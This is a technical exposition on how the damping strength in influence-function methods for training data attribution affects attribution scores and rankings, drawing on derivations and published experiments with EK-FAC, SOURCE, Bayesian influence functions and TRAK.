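The paper tested this interpretation on four tabular datasets, on CIFAR-10, and on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. It trained each model further with one example left out, repeated this for 50 or 100 examples, and averaged the results over 100 random batch orders. It then computed the cosine similarity between the measured effects and each method's scores.

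After a little further training, the plain dot product of gradients was among the closest matches, but its accuracy fell as training continued. Scores from conjugate gradients and LiSSA, with a damped Gauss-Newton matrix and $\lambda=0.01$, stayed as accurate or improved, though they never matched the dot product at its best. On one census dataset, conjugate gradients became more accurate than the dot product later in training. LiSSA was consistently worse with the full Hessian than with the Gauss-Newton matrix, possibly because 0.01 left too small a margin over the negative eigenvalues.

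Similarity was much lower on CIFAR-10 and SST-2 than on the tabular data. The paper also reports that, on two small regression datasets, the scores were almost uncorrelated with the results of retraining from scratch without each example in turn. So a damped score may be a poor measure of what an example contributed to the original training run, even where it describes the finished model's sensitivity fairly well.

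The paper also reports that $\lambda=0.01$ predicted further training better than $\lambda=0.001$, and that similarity rose with $\lambda$. Poor quadratic approximations over long distances could explain this. The plain dot product, which corresponds to very strong damping, works well early and gets worse later. The amount of training explains this change, but a distance limit alone doesn't.

### Limited training time

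The undamped formula describes parameters that have fully adjusted to a change in the data, but a real training run ends after a finite number of steps. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* derives a score from those steps and calls the method SOURCE. The simplest case is $K$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, with a small extra weight $\epsilon$ on example $z_m$ throughout:

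$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\big(\nabla J(\theta_k)+\epsilon\nabla L(z_m,\theta_k)\big).$$

Let $d_k$ be the derivative of $\theta_k$ with respect to $\epsilon$. If the Hessian $H$ and the gradient $g_m$ stay the same throughout training, differentiating the update at $\epsilon=0$ gives

$$d_{k+1}=(I-\eta H)\,d_k-\eta g_m,\qquad d_0=0.$$

Each step pushes the parameters by $-\eta g_m$ and multiplies all the earlier pushes by $I-\eta H$. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\sigma$, the pushes form the same series as LiSSA's steps, with $\eta$ in place of $1/s$, and add up to $-g_m$'s component times

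$$ \frac{1-(1-\eta\sigma)^K}{\sigma}\approx\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

The approximation holds when $\eta\sigma$ is small. In a steep direction, the old pushes fade and the sum settles at $1/\sigma$, as in the undamped formula. In a flat direction nothing fades, so $K$ pushes of size $\eta$ add up to $\eta K$. The damped weight $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ has the same steep limit, and its flat limit is $1/\lambda$. The flat limits match if

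$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\eta K}.$$

A learning rate of 0.1 and 10,000 steps give $\lambda=0.001$. The table compares the weights for this case.

| Curvature $\sigma$ | Undamped $1/\sigma$ | Training-time filter | Damped, $\lambda=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 632 | 500 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 952 | 909 |
| 0 | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| −0.0001 | −10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 |
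| −0.001 | −1,000 | 1,718 | none |
| −0.01 | −100 | 2,200,000 | −111 |

Stopping LiSSA early introduces an error because the number of solver steps is unrelated to the model. Here, $K$ is instead the number of steps used to train the model, so giving flat directions a smaller weight is correct.

This also gives a way to rank examples A and B, whose order depends on $\lambda$. With the query gradient $(1,\,0.1)$, A scores 1.00 whenever $\eta K$ is 10 or more. B scores 0.30 at $\eta K=10$, 1.15 at $\eta K=100$ and 6.5 at $\eta K=1{,}000$. A is more influential after a short training run and B after a long one, so the correct ranking depends on training time.

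The same pattern holds for further training. The final-model-only paper trained its network for Concrete, a regression dataset of about 1,000 examples, for 1,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.3. Each epoch took about 8 steps, so $\eta K$ was about 2,400 and the implied $\lambda$ is 0.0004. The further training lasted up to 500 epochs at a learning rate of 0.03, which implies $\lambda\approx4$ after the first epoch and $\lambda\approx0.008$ at the end. A $\lambda$ of 4 gives nearly a dot product in most directions, while 0.008 is close to the 0.01 that the paper used for its damped scores. The appropriate $\lambda$ for the same trained network therefore depends on which stretch of training the user asks about.

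### What the training-time formula assumes

SOURCE handles random batches by averaging over the order in which the examples appear. It assumes the gradients and Hessians have a constant mean and are independent from one step to the next. Neither assumption is quite true, because the network changes during training and consecutive steps start from nearly the same parameters.

The formula $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$ also assumes plain gradient descent. Optimizers such as Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescale the step for each parameter. If a fixed diagonal matrix $P$ describes this rescaling, the steps in flat directions add up to $\eta KP$. The matching damping is then $P^{-1}/(\eta K)$, which is not a multiple of the identity, so parameters that take smaller steps need stronger damping. The paper extends its derivation to such optimizers.

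Adam divides each parameter's step by roughly the square root of its average squared gradient. A layer with squared gradients 100 times as large takes steps about a tenth as large, so it should get about ten times as much damping. Grosse and colleagues' rule for EK-FAC, which sets $\lambda$ to a tenth of each layer's mean eigenvalue, would give that layer about 100 times as much. Under plain gradient descent, all layers should get the same $\lambda$. Matching damping to training time therefore justifies increasing it with a layer's curvature under Adam, but less steeply than that rule does.

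The training-time filter needs no margin to handle negative curvature. At $\sigma=-0.001$ its weight is about 1,718, whereas the plain inverse gives −1,000 and damping with the matching $\lambda$ is undefined because $\sigma+\lambda=0$. The weight is positive because each step moves downhill on the upweighted example's loss, and it is finite because training ends. Replacing the filter with $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ loses this advantage, since the approximation is good only when $\sigma$ is well above $-\lambda$.

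But the filter grows exponentially as the curvature becomes more negative. The weight of 2.2 million at $\sigma=-0.01$ would be correct only if the curvature stayed at −0.01 for all 10,000 steps. The measurements by Alain and colleagues make this implausible, since the direction with the most negative curvature at one point in training had positive curvature at many others. In practice, SOURCE uses EK-FAC, and the paper gives numerical stability as one reason. EK-FAC has no negative eigenvalues, so the paper's experiments don't test how the filter handles negative curvature.

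### Several stages of training

To allow for changes in the gradients and curvature during training, SOURCE divides the run into segments and averages both over the saved checkpoints in each segment. A later segment with learning rate $\eta$ and $K$ steps multiplies the parameter change from an earlier segment by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$ along a direction of curvature $\sigma$.

Suppose training has two segments with the same curvature and $\eta K=1{,}000$ each, and an example appears only in the first. The example's final weight is 0.005 where the curvature is 0.01 and 861 where the curvature is 0.0001, because the second segment erases its effect in steep directions and leaves most of it in flat ones. No single $\lambda$ can reproduce these weights, because damping leaves the weight in steep directions close to $1/\sigma$.

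The experiments use LDS to compare SOURCE with other methods, including influence functions based on EK-FAC. With six checkpoints and three segments from a single training run, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task. When scores were averaged over several runs, it had the highest LDS on all tasks except CIFAR-10. As expected from the derivation, its advantage was especially clear for models trained for only three epochs on partly corrupted data, where influence functions did worse than TracIn.

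SOURCE also did well at finding influential examples in the first dataset when a model was trained on two datasets in sequence. Influence functions can't separate the two stages, so they were applied to the combined data. Both in this setting and for the models with short training, SOURCE usually beat the other methods' averages over several runs, even when it used only a single training run.

These results support taking the training run into account, but they are weaker evidence for the specific value $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$. SOURCE also uses gradients and curvature from earlier checkpoints, while a damped score uses only those at the final parameters. SOURCE with a single segment could also be effective, but several segments usually did better. Isolating the effect of $\lambda$ would require applying the training-time filter to the final checkpoint alone and comparing it with other damping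 strengths.

### A probability distribution around the trained parameters

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single set of trained parameters with a probability distribution centred on it. If $J$ is the average training loss, the density is

$$p(\theta)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(-N\,J(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^\star\|^2\Big).$$

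The first term favours parameters with a low training loss. The second, with strength $\gamma$, keeps the distribution near the trained parameters $\theta^\star$. If $N$ is the number of training examples and the loss is a negative log-probability, the distribution is a Bayesian posterior with a prior centred on $\theta^\star$. In practice, Kreer and colleagues treat $N$ as a tunable setting.

If the loss on one training example is given slightly more weight in the exponent, the expected query loss changes at a rate of minus the covariance between the two losses under this distribution. With the sign convention used here, the influence score is the covariance. It is positive if parameters that have lower loss on the training example also tend to have lower loss on the query.

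Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics can estimate this covariance without a Hessian. It starts at $\theta^\star$, takes small steps down the gradient of the negated exponent using a random batch, and adds Gaussian noise to each step. The score for a training example and a query is the covariance between their losses after each step, taken over all steps of several independent runs.

To connect this to damping, Kreer and colleagues assume that $\theta^\star$ is a local minimum and approximate the distribution by a Gaussian. The negative exponent has the Hessian $NH+\gamma I$ at $\theta^\star$, so the Gaussian has the covariance matrix $C=(NH+\gamma I)^{-1}$. If both losses are approximately linear in the parameters, their covariance is

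$$g_q^\top C\,g_m=\frac1N\,g_q^\top\Big(H+\frac{\gamma}{N}I\Big)^{-1}g_m .$$

This is the damped score with $\lambda=\gamma/N$, up to a constant factor. The damped score omits the next term, $\frac12\mathrm{tr}(H_qCH_mC)$, which involves the Hessians of the query loss and the training example's loss.

Kreer and colleagues' $\gamma$ applies to a summed loss, so it must be divided by $N$ to compare it with strengths from papers that use the average loss. The table makes this conversion.

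| Experiment | $N$ | $\gamma$ | Implied $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 200 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Fine-tuning Pythia-14M | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 |
| Comparing influential images, Inception-v1 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Relating individual tokens, Pythia-2.8B | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 |

These values are large, and in directions of low curvature they make the leading term close to a dot product of gradients. But strong damping doesn't guarantee that the leading term is accurate. At $\gamma=10{,}000$, each weight varies by about 0.01 in a flat direction, which adds up to a typical distance of about 14 from the trained parameters over the ResNet-9's 1.97 million weights. The losses may be far from linear over that distance, so the higher-order terms could matter.

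Unlike the damped formula, the covariance is well defined for any positive $\gamma$, even where the curvature is negative. The loss can't fall below zero, so the distribution spreads only until the loss or the localizing term stops it. An example's score on itself is a variance, so it can't be negative. But the result that the leading term equals the damped score requires $\gamma/N$ to exceed the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue, because otherwise the Gaussian approximation doesn't exist.

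Short sampling runs add their own regularization. Along a direction where the negative exponent has curvature $c=N\sigma+\gamma$, the variance after $T$ plain Langevin steps of size $\varepsilon$ is about $(1-e^{-\varepsilon Tc})/c$. This has the same form as the training-time filter, with $\varepsilon T$ in place of $\eta K$. In Kreer and colleagues' speed tests on the Pythia models, $\gamma$ was 300 and each run had 500 steps of size $5\times10^{-6}$. With plain steps, the variance in a flat direction would have reached only 53% of its final value. The group often uses a version of Langevin sampling that rescales the steps, which would change this figure.

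### Retraining tests of the Bayesian score

For CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues compared their scores with the losses of 100 ResNet-9 models retrained on random subsets, and repeated the experiment with five seeds. The Bayesian score performed about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better on smaller sets of training examples and slightly worse on larger ones. Both consistently beat the plain dot product and a single-model version of TRAK, although all results varied substantially between seeds.

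Two features of this test make it hard to compare with others. First, the LDS formula as printed ranks the queries within each retrained model, whereas the usual LDS ranks the retrained models for each query. A method could therefore score well partly by predicting which queries are hard. Second, the retrained models had only one epoch of training, while the model used to compute the scores had eight. Their epochs also had fewer steps, because they trained on subsets of the data with the same batch size. At the same learning rate, the training-time formula would therefore give a $\lambda$ more than eight times as large for the retrained models as for the original.

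The Bayesian score did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts and obtained these results:

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian score | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The best figure they found in a wide search over settings was 0.110. They attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of sampling and expect better samplers to close it. In their language-model experiments, they also sampled only the attention weights, which may have missed some of the training examples' influence.

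The Bayesian approach replaces the choice of $\lambda$ with choices of $\gamma$ and $N$, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to choose either. On CIFAR-10, they varied $\gamma$ from 1,000 to 100,000 and $N$ from 100 to 3,000, so the implied $\lambda$ ranged from 0.33 to 1,000. When they discarded the first 100 steps of each run, LDS stayed stable across these settings as long as the recorded losses had settled. The EK-FAC scores in the main comparison used a damping strength of only $10^{-8}$, yet they did about as well as Bayesian scores with an implied $\lambda$ of 50. Similar LDS values therefore don't show that two methods estimate the same quantity or rank the same training examples highest.

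## How much the damping strength changes scores and rankings

The most direct way to measure the effect of the damping strength $\lambda$ is to score the same training examples for the same query at two values of $\lambda$ and compare the rankings. The trained model, the curvature matrix and the solver must stay the same, and the solver must converge both times. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* uses the same kind of comparison to test a compressed format for gradients. It compares compressed scores with ordinary EK-FAC scores on the language model OLMo 2, using 1,000 training examples and 100 queries. It reports Spearman's correlation between the complete rankings and NDCG@20, which measures how well the top 20 examples under EK-FAC stay in the top 20, with more weight on those near the top.

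Few published studies directly compare the scores or rankings from two values of $\lambda$, and the closest one gives no numbers. Most of the evidence is about how well scores computed with different values of $\lambda$ predict the results of retraining, or how often the top-ranked examples have some known property.

### When a tenfold change matters

The scarcity is surprising, because comparing two rankings requires no retraining. For the empirical Fisher there is even a simple formula for the result. Suppose that the average training gradient is zero, and let $q_k$ be the query gradient's component along the eigenvector $u_k$. The training gradients' components along $u_k$ then have mean zero and variance $\sigma_k$, and their components along different eigenvectors are uncorrelated. With weights $w_k=1/(\sigma_k+\lambda)$ and $w'_k=1/(\sigma_k+\lambda')$, the Pearson correlation between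 the scores at $\lambda$ and the scores at $\lambda'$ is

$$\frac{\sum_k\sigma_kq_k^2\,w_kw'_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k\sigma_kq_k^2\,w_k^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_k\sigma_kq_k^2\,w_k'^2}}.$$

This example uses the earlier spectrum, which has 900 directions with curvature 1 and 400,000 with curvature $10^{-5}$, and a query that resembles the training examples, so that $q_k^2=\sigma_k$.

| Change in $\lambda$ | Correlation between the two lists of scores |
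|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.63 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | above 0.999 |
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.48 |

$\lambda$ increases tenfold in each of the first three rows, but only the first increase changes the scores much. The flat directions account for 79% of the variance of the scores at $\lambda=0.0001$ but only 4% at $\lambda=0.001$, so further damping has little left to remove. The eigenvalues of a real network spread over many orders of magnitude, so the transition would be more gradual, but the effect of a given change in $\lambda$ would still depend on where $\lambda$ falls in the spectrum.

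### Direct comparisons of rankings

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, come closest to measuring this effect directly. They trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1 and on about 800 images of the handwritten letters A and B. They inverted the exact Hessian, which rules out solver error, and observed that small changes in damping changed the scores "a lot". They give no figures, so we can't tell whether the rankings changed or only the size of the scores. The exact Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues, and a $\lambda$ just above the magnitude of one of them would make the scores this sensitive.

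They do give figures for a different change, retraining the network from another random initialization. The table shows their MNIST results, averaged over 200 test images and six pairs of networks. The last column gives the overlap between the top tenths of the two rankings, which would be about 10% if the rankings were unrelated.

| Method | Spearman correlation | Overlap of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
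| Influence functions | 0.014 | 26% |
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.037 | 19% |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.664 | 59% |

As damping increases, the rankings approach those from dot products, so with enough damping they must become much more consistent between networks. This suggests that much of the variation comes from the directions that damping suppresses. However, consistent rankings aren't necessarily useful. K and Søgaard also tested how well each method found training examples planted to corrupt the model, and the most stable methods, including dot products, did worst.

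The first row also shows why one statistic isn't enough to compare two rankings. The correlation for influence functions is practically zero, but the top tenths of the two rankings overlap more than twice as much as they would if the rankings were unrelated. This is possibly because examples with large gradients get scores far from zero in both networks, but with signs that vary between the networks. Such examples often reach the top tenth of both rankings without making the full rankings agree.

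*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* searched 100,000 training sequences for those most influential on an 810-million-parameter language model's response to a query about shutting down an AI system. It ranked them with EK-FAC, which used moderate damping, and with dot products, which correspond to the strong-damping limit. The top sequence under EK-FAC shared the phrase "as long as possible" with the query, while the top sequence under dot products contained instructions for a craft project. The top example can therefore change completely between the two damping strengths, but this comparison of one query doesn't show at what $\lambda$ the change happens.

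### What a change in LDS means

LDS is indirect evidence about rankings. It does not depend on the overall size of the scores, and adding the same number to every score does not change it, because the subsets are all the same size. So if LDS changes when only $\lambda$ changes, the scores must have changed relative to one another.

The LDS can stay the same even when the scores change a lot. Two sets of predictions can each have a Pearson correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes of retraining and a correlation as low as −0.5 with each other.

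Whether LDS rises or falls with $\lambda$ depends on how the retrained models behave. Wang and colleagues show that the average gradient of a random subset has a covariance matrix proportional to the empirical Fisher. Each direction therefore contributes an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma_k\,q_k^2}{(\sigma_k+\lambda)^2}$$

to the variance of the predictions over subsets. Suppose that the query gradient has a component of 1 in a steep direction with curvature 1 and a component of 0.1 in a flat direction with curvature 0.0001. Without damping, the steep direction contributes 1 to the variance and the flat one contributes 100.

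We can compare two extreme possibilities for retraining. In one, changing the training subset affects the query only through the steep direction, perhaps because training stops before the parameters move far along the flat one. In the other, the retrained models behave exactly as the undamped formula predicts. The table gives the Pearson correlation between predictions and outcomes.

| $\lambda$ | Only the steep direction matters | The undamped formula is exact |
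|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 multiplies the LDS correlation by five in one case and divides it by five in the other. The predictions change in the same way in both cases, so the direction of the change in LDS shows whether the flat terms were helping to predict retraining.

### Large effects on LDS

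Wang and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments on this question, using a fully connected network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2 (a two-class version of CIFAR-10) and GPT-2 on WikiText2. They varied one or two settings of each attribution method at a time, kept the others at their defaults, and measured LDS with 50 retrained models. With conjugate gradients, LDS tripled when $\lambda$ rose from 0.0001 to 0.01.

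This shows that the relative scores changed, but damping of flat directions isn't the only possible cause. By default, the solver ran for exactly 10 iterations, whether or not it had converged. A larger $\lambda$ makes the linear system easier to solve, so 10 iterations should come closer to the exact answer. The scores also used the damped Hessian, which can still have negative eigenvalues, so raising $\lambda$ could have corrected the sign of some terms. But stopping early also limits the weight of flat directions, which could have hidden part of the effect of $\lambda$.

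LiSSA's default settings have a similar problem. Using a scale of 5 and 1,000 steps adds the hidden damping of 0.005 calculated earlier, which is five times the default $\lambda$ of 0.001, so lowering $\lambda$ further could have little effect on LDS.

The same paper's experiments with the empirical Fisher avoid these complications. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and most of the experiments first reduced the gradients to 512 or 4,096 dimensions, so the matrix was small enough to invert directly. The experiments covered logistic regression and fully connected networks on MNIST, the ResNet-9, and a transformer trained on piano music. As $\lambda$ increased from near zero, LDS often rose to a single peak and then fell. The $\lambda$ picked by Wang and colleagues' selection rule generally gave a much better LDS than no damping. The height of the curve depended on whether the subsets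 contained a quarter, half or three-quarters of the training data, but its shape was similar.

The rise at small $\lambda$ also has some theoretical support. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a version of LDS based on Pearson's correlation initially increases with $\lambda$. They assume, among other things, that query gradients are distributed across the eigenvectors roughly as training gradients are, and that the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is small enough. They acknowledge that the assumptions don't always hold strictly.

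This seems to conflict with the earlier MNIST and FashionMNIST experiments, in which LDS rose as an iterative solver made progress in directions of low curvature. That progress in effect reduced the solver's implicit damping. Both findings can hold if LDS peaks at some damping strength, because reducing damping would then raise LDS up to the peak and lower it after that. The experiments also used different curvature matrices, so their peaks may have been at different values of $\lambda$.

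Other settings can matter as much as $\lambda$. Wang and colleagues found that most methods were very sensitive to which training epoch the scored model came from. In one comparison, epoch 5 worked best for the MNIST network but poorly for the ResNet-9. They were surprised that later epochs could give worse scores and did not determine why. For methods that use the empirical Fisher, the matrix shrinks during training, so a fixed $\lambda$ damps it more strongly, which may partly explain the worse scores.

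### Random projection adds its own damping

Many methods for large models compress each gradient before computing the curvature matrix. They multiply the gradient by a matrix $P^\top$, which reduces it from $p$ numbers to a much smaller number $\tilde p$. If $F$ is the empirical Fisher, the score becomes

$$g_q^\top P\,(P^\top FP+\lambda I)^{-1}P^\top g_m .$$

TRAK and LoGra, the method introduced in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, both use scores of roughly this form. Wang and colleagues found that LDS was more sensitive to $\lambda$ for both methods when the projection dimension $\tilde p$ was higher. This explains why Park and colleagues had found that TRAK's LDS could fall as the dimension increased, even though a larger projection preserves more information. TRAK uses $\lambda=0$ by default. With 8,192 dimensions, its LDS was poor when $\lambda$ was small, but with a well-chosen $\lambda$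 it was higher than with fewer dimensions.

Wang and colleagues explain that the compressed matrix is closer to singular at higher dimensions. We can make this more precise for a random $P$ whose entries are scaled to preserve lengths on average. Each eigenvector $u_k$ then becomes a random vector $P^\top u_k$ with a length of about 1, and contributes $\sigma_k$ times the outer product of that vector with itself. When the flat directions far outnumber the $\tilde p$ dimensions, these contributions spread almost evenly over the compressed space:

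$$\sum_{k\ \text{flat}}\sigma_k\,(P^\top u_k)(P^\top u_k)^\top\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\tilde p}\Big(\sum_{k\ \text{flat}}\sigma_k\Big)I .$$

This is the same as adding damping with a strength equal to the total flat curvature divided by $\tilde p$. Suppose that 100 directions have curvature 1 and 400,000 have curvature $10^{-5}$, so the total flat curvature is 4. The last column of the table shows the factor by which raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.01 reduces the weight of the flat part of the compressed space.

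| Projection dimension | Hidden damping | Reduction in flat weight |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.0078 | 2.3 times |
| 4,096 | 0.00098 | 11 times |
| 8,192 | 0.00049 | 21 times |

At 512 dimensions, $\lambda=0$ can work well because the projection already provides substantial damping. Increasing the dimension to 8,192 removes fifteen-sixteenths of that damping, so $\lambda$ has to replace it. If the dimension also exceeds the number of training examples, the compressed matrix must be singular, because $F$ is an average of one outer product per example.

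*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* treats damping as a soft limit on the contribution of small gradient components, and projection as a hard limit that keeps only the components within the chosen subspace. This description fits LoGra well when it uses K-FAC to choose directions with high curvature, as the paper proposes. A random projection doesn't select directions by curvature, so its effect is closer to that of damping than to that of an eigenvalue cutoff.

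Comparing sensitivity across methods also requires putting $\lambda$ on a common scale. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* measures LDS over a range of damping strengths for both K-FAC and TRAK. It divides TRAK's $\lambda$ values by the dataset size because they apply to the summed loss.

### Small effects on retrieval

Sindlinger and colleagues found much smaller effects in a language model. They trained one GPT-2-style model on 5.6 billion tokens and another on the same text without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical phenomenon. They then took pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for which only the first model preferred the grammatical one. For each pair, they ranked 500,000 training sentences by the difference between their influence on the two sentences. Precision@10 is the percentage of the ten highest-ranked sentences that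 contain the phenomenon.

The table shows how this percentage changed when $\lambda$ rose from 0.01 to 0.1. The last column is for a version of K-FAC that damps the two Kronecker factors separately. Negative polarity items are words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative context.

| Phenomenon | EK-FAC | K-FAC | K-FAC, factors damped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 35.3 → 37.3 | 35.7 → 37.6 | 32.2 → 33.6 |
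| Quantifiers after "there is" | 88.8 → 90.0 | 86.8 → 88.8 | 82.9 → 86.5 |
| Word order in questions | 48.5 → 48.1 | 47.6 → 48.1 | 47.2 → 46.8 |
| Negative polarity items | 48.8 → 48.8 | 50.0 → 49.1 | 48.5 → 49.4 |
| Mean | 55.4 → 56.1 | 55.0 → 55.9 | 52.7 → 54.1 |

The mean rose by 0.7 to 1.4 points, and no single result changed by more than 3.6 points. Either value of $\lambda$ would work about equally well for a user who only wants to find sentences that contain the phenomenon.

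This is only weak evidence that the rankings stayed the same. If many training sentences contain the phenomenon, changing $\lambda$ could replace all ten top sentences with ten others that also contain it, and Precision@10 wouldn't change. Another comparison in the same paper shows that methods can have similar Precision@10 even when their rankings differ considerably. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.1, Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of applying the curvature matrix, using 16 sentence pairs per phenomenon. One method scored queries in batches and approximated their gradients with low-rank matrices. Its rankings of the training sentences that contained the phenomenon had Spearman correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those of the other methods, but its Precision@10 was at most 6 points below the best.

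Their scores are also less sensitive to $\lambda$ than ordinary influence scores, because they use a form of normalization. They multiply each gradient by $(\hat H+\lambda I)^{-1/2}$, where $\hat H$ is the curvature estimate, and scale the result to unit length. For a single query, this is equivalent to dividing the damped score by

$$\sqrt{g_q^\top(\hat H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_q}\;\sqrt{g_m^\top(\hat H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_m}.$$

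The second factor is the square root of the training example's self-influence at the same $\lambda$. An example with a large gradient component in a flat direction can get a very high score when $\lambda$ is small, but its self-influence is also high, so normalization removes part of the increase. In the earlier comparison of examples A and B, the ratio of B's score to A's fell from 10.2 to 0.21 as $\lambda$ grew. With normalization it falls only from 3.2 to 0.80, although their ranking still reverses.

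Two values of $\lambda$ also cover little of the possible range. In the same study, gradient similarity, the limit of strong damping, was consistently the weakest of the three main methods, and K-FAC was the best on all four grammatical phenomena. Damping strength must therefore matter somewhere above 0.1, even though changing $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.1 had little effect.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* also reports robustness to damping, but its claim is about the comparison between methods. In every setting, its own estimator had the highest rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing groups of similar examples. One method can beat another at every $\lambda$ even if both methods' rankings of training examples change with $\lambda$.

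### Weight decay is a different experiment

K and Søgaard cite *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) for earlier evidence of sensitivity to damping, but its most relevant regularization result is about weight decay. As networks became deeper, the curvature of the loss increased and influence estimates correlated less with the measured effects of retraining. Raising the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 substantially reduced the curvature and raised the Spearman correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

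This is a large improvement, but stronger weight decay produces a different trained model, as in the 2019 experiments on removing groups of examples. If $\lambda$ also stays fixed while weight decay lowers the curvature, the damping increases relative to the spectrum. The result is good evidence that influence functions work better on some models than on others, but it doesn't show how much the ranking for a given model depends on $\lambda$.

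### How large and small effects can both be right

The large effect in the conjugate-gradient experiments is consistent with the small effect in the language-model experiments. Wang and colleagues raised $\lambda$ a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, while Sindlinger and colleagues raised it tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1. In the example spectrum at the start of this section, the correlation between the scores before and after is 0.48 for the first change and above 0.999 for the second.

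However, the two studies used different models and curvature matrices, so equal values of $\lambda$ need not mean equal damping. In the version of K-FAC that damps each factor separately, $\lambda$ sets the damping as a multiple of the factor's mean eigenvalue, not as an absolute amount. To compare the studies properly, we would need the distribution of eigenvalues in each, weighted by how much of the query gradient lies along each eigenvector.

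How important $\lambda$ seems also depends on how the scores are tested. One test compares the scores at each $\lambda$ with retraining under the matching damping penalty, the target Bae and colleagues derive for them. Because this target changes with $\lambda$, the agreement could be excellent at every $\lambda$ even if the most influential examples changed completely. LDS avoids this problem by using the same retrained models for every $\lambda$, and Precision@10 avoids it by counting sentences with a fixed property. But both measure how useful a ranking is for one purpose, and many different rankings can be equally useful. Someone who wants to name the ten training examples behind a particular output needs to know how much the top-ten lists at several values of $\lambda$ overlap. With EK-FAC, calculating this overlap requires only rescoring the same gradients with different denominators.

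## How to choose the damping strength

The obvious way to choose $\lambda$ is to compute LDS at several values and keep the one with the highest score. This takes a lot of compute because LDS requires retraining models on many random subsets of the training data, so most users rely on a default value or a rule based on the eigenvalues.

### What tuning by retraining costs

One set of retrained models is enough to test any number of values of $\lambda$, because only the predictions depend on $\lambda$. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* tests 28 versions of the influence score against a single set of losses, which come from GPT-2 models retrained on 100 random halves of WikiText-2. The developers of Kronfluence, a software library for influence functions, had already released these losses.

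Tests that remove the highest-ranked examples take much more compute to repeat, because a new $\lambda$ gives a new list of examples to remove. The same paper's removal test takes 30 training runs for each ranking, one for each combination of six removal sizes and five random seeds. Testing ten values of $\lambda$ this way would take up to 300 runs.

Scoring takes time even with shared models. The sweeps by Wang and colleagues, which covered $\lambda$ and other settings, took about 100 hours on four A100 GPUs, not counting retraining. Released models also exist for only a few benchmarks. Reusing the best $\lambda$ from one of those benchmarks is risky, because Wang and colleagues found that the best settings vary with the dataset and the model.

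Checking agreement with a trusted method takes less compute, but it can't select $\lambda$. Across the 28 versions of the score on GPT-2, those with closer agreement with EK-FAC on the top 20 examples also tended to have higher LDS, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But EK-FAC needs its own $\lambda$, so choosing the $\lambda$ that gives the closest agreement would just recover the one EK-FAC already uses.

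### Fixed defaults

Wang and colleagues list the following defaults, which they took from the papers that introduced the methods. The last column gives other default settings that affect the regularization.

| Method | Default $\lambda$ | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0 | Projection to 512 dimensions (2,048 for GPT-2) |
| Explicit inverse of the Hessian | 0.00001 | Last layer only |
| LiSSA | 0.001 | Scale 5, 1,000 steps |
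| LoGra | 0.001 | Projection to 64 × 64 dimensions |
| Conjugate gradients | 0.01 | 10 iterations |

Conjugate gradients and LiSSA approximate the same inverse, $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$, but their default values of $\lambda$ differ tenfold. A user who switches solvers and leaves $\lambda$ at its default therefore changes the quantity being estimated. The explicit inverse has a much smaller default, which is easier to defend because the Hessian of a linear last layer with softmax cross-entropy has no negative eigenvalues.

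A default $\lambda$ also depends on how the curvature matrix is scaled. Wang and colleagues add $\lambda$ to the *average* outer product of the training gradients, while *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), a method for compressing gradients, adds it to the *sum*. With $n$ examples, a $\lambda$ on the sum acts like $\lambda/n$ on the average, as with a summed loss. The largest dataset in the *LoRIF* experiments has 3.8 million examples, so adding 0.001 to the sum would be like adding $2.6\times10^{-10}$ to the average, which is almost no damping.

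For language models, the loss on an example can also be a sum or an average over its tokens. Switching from an average to a sum over 512 tokens multiplies the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ by 512. It multiplies the empirical Fisher by $512^2$, or about 262,000, because each entry is a product of two gradient components.

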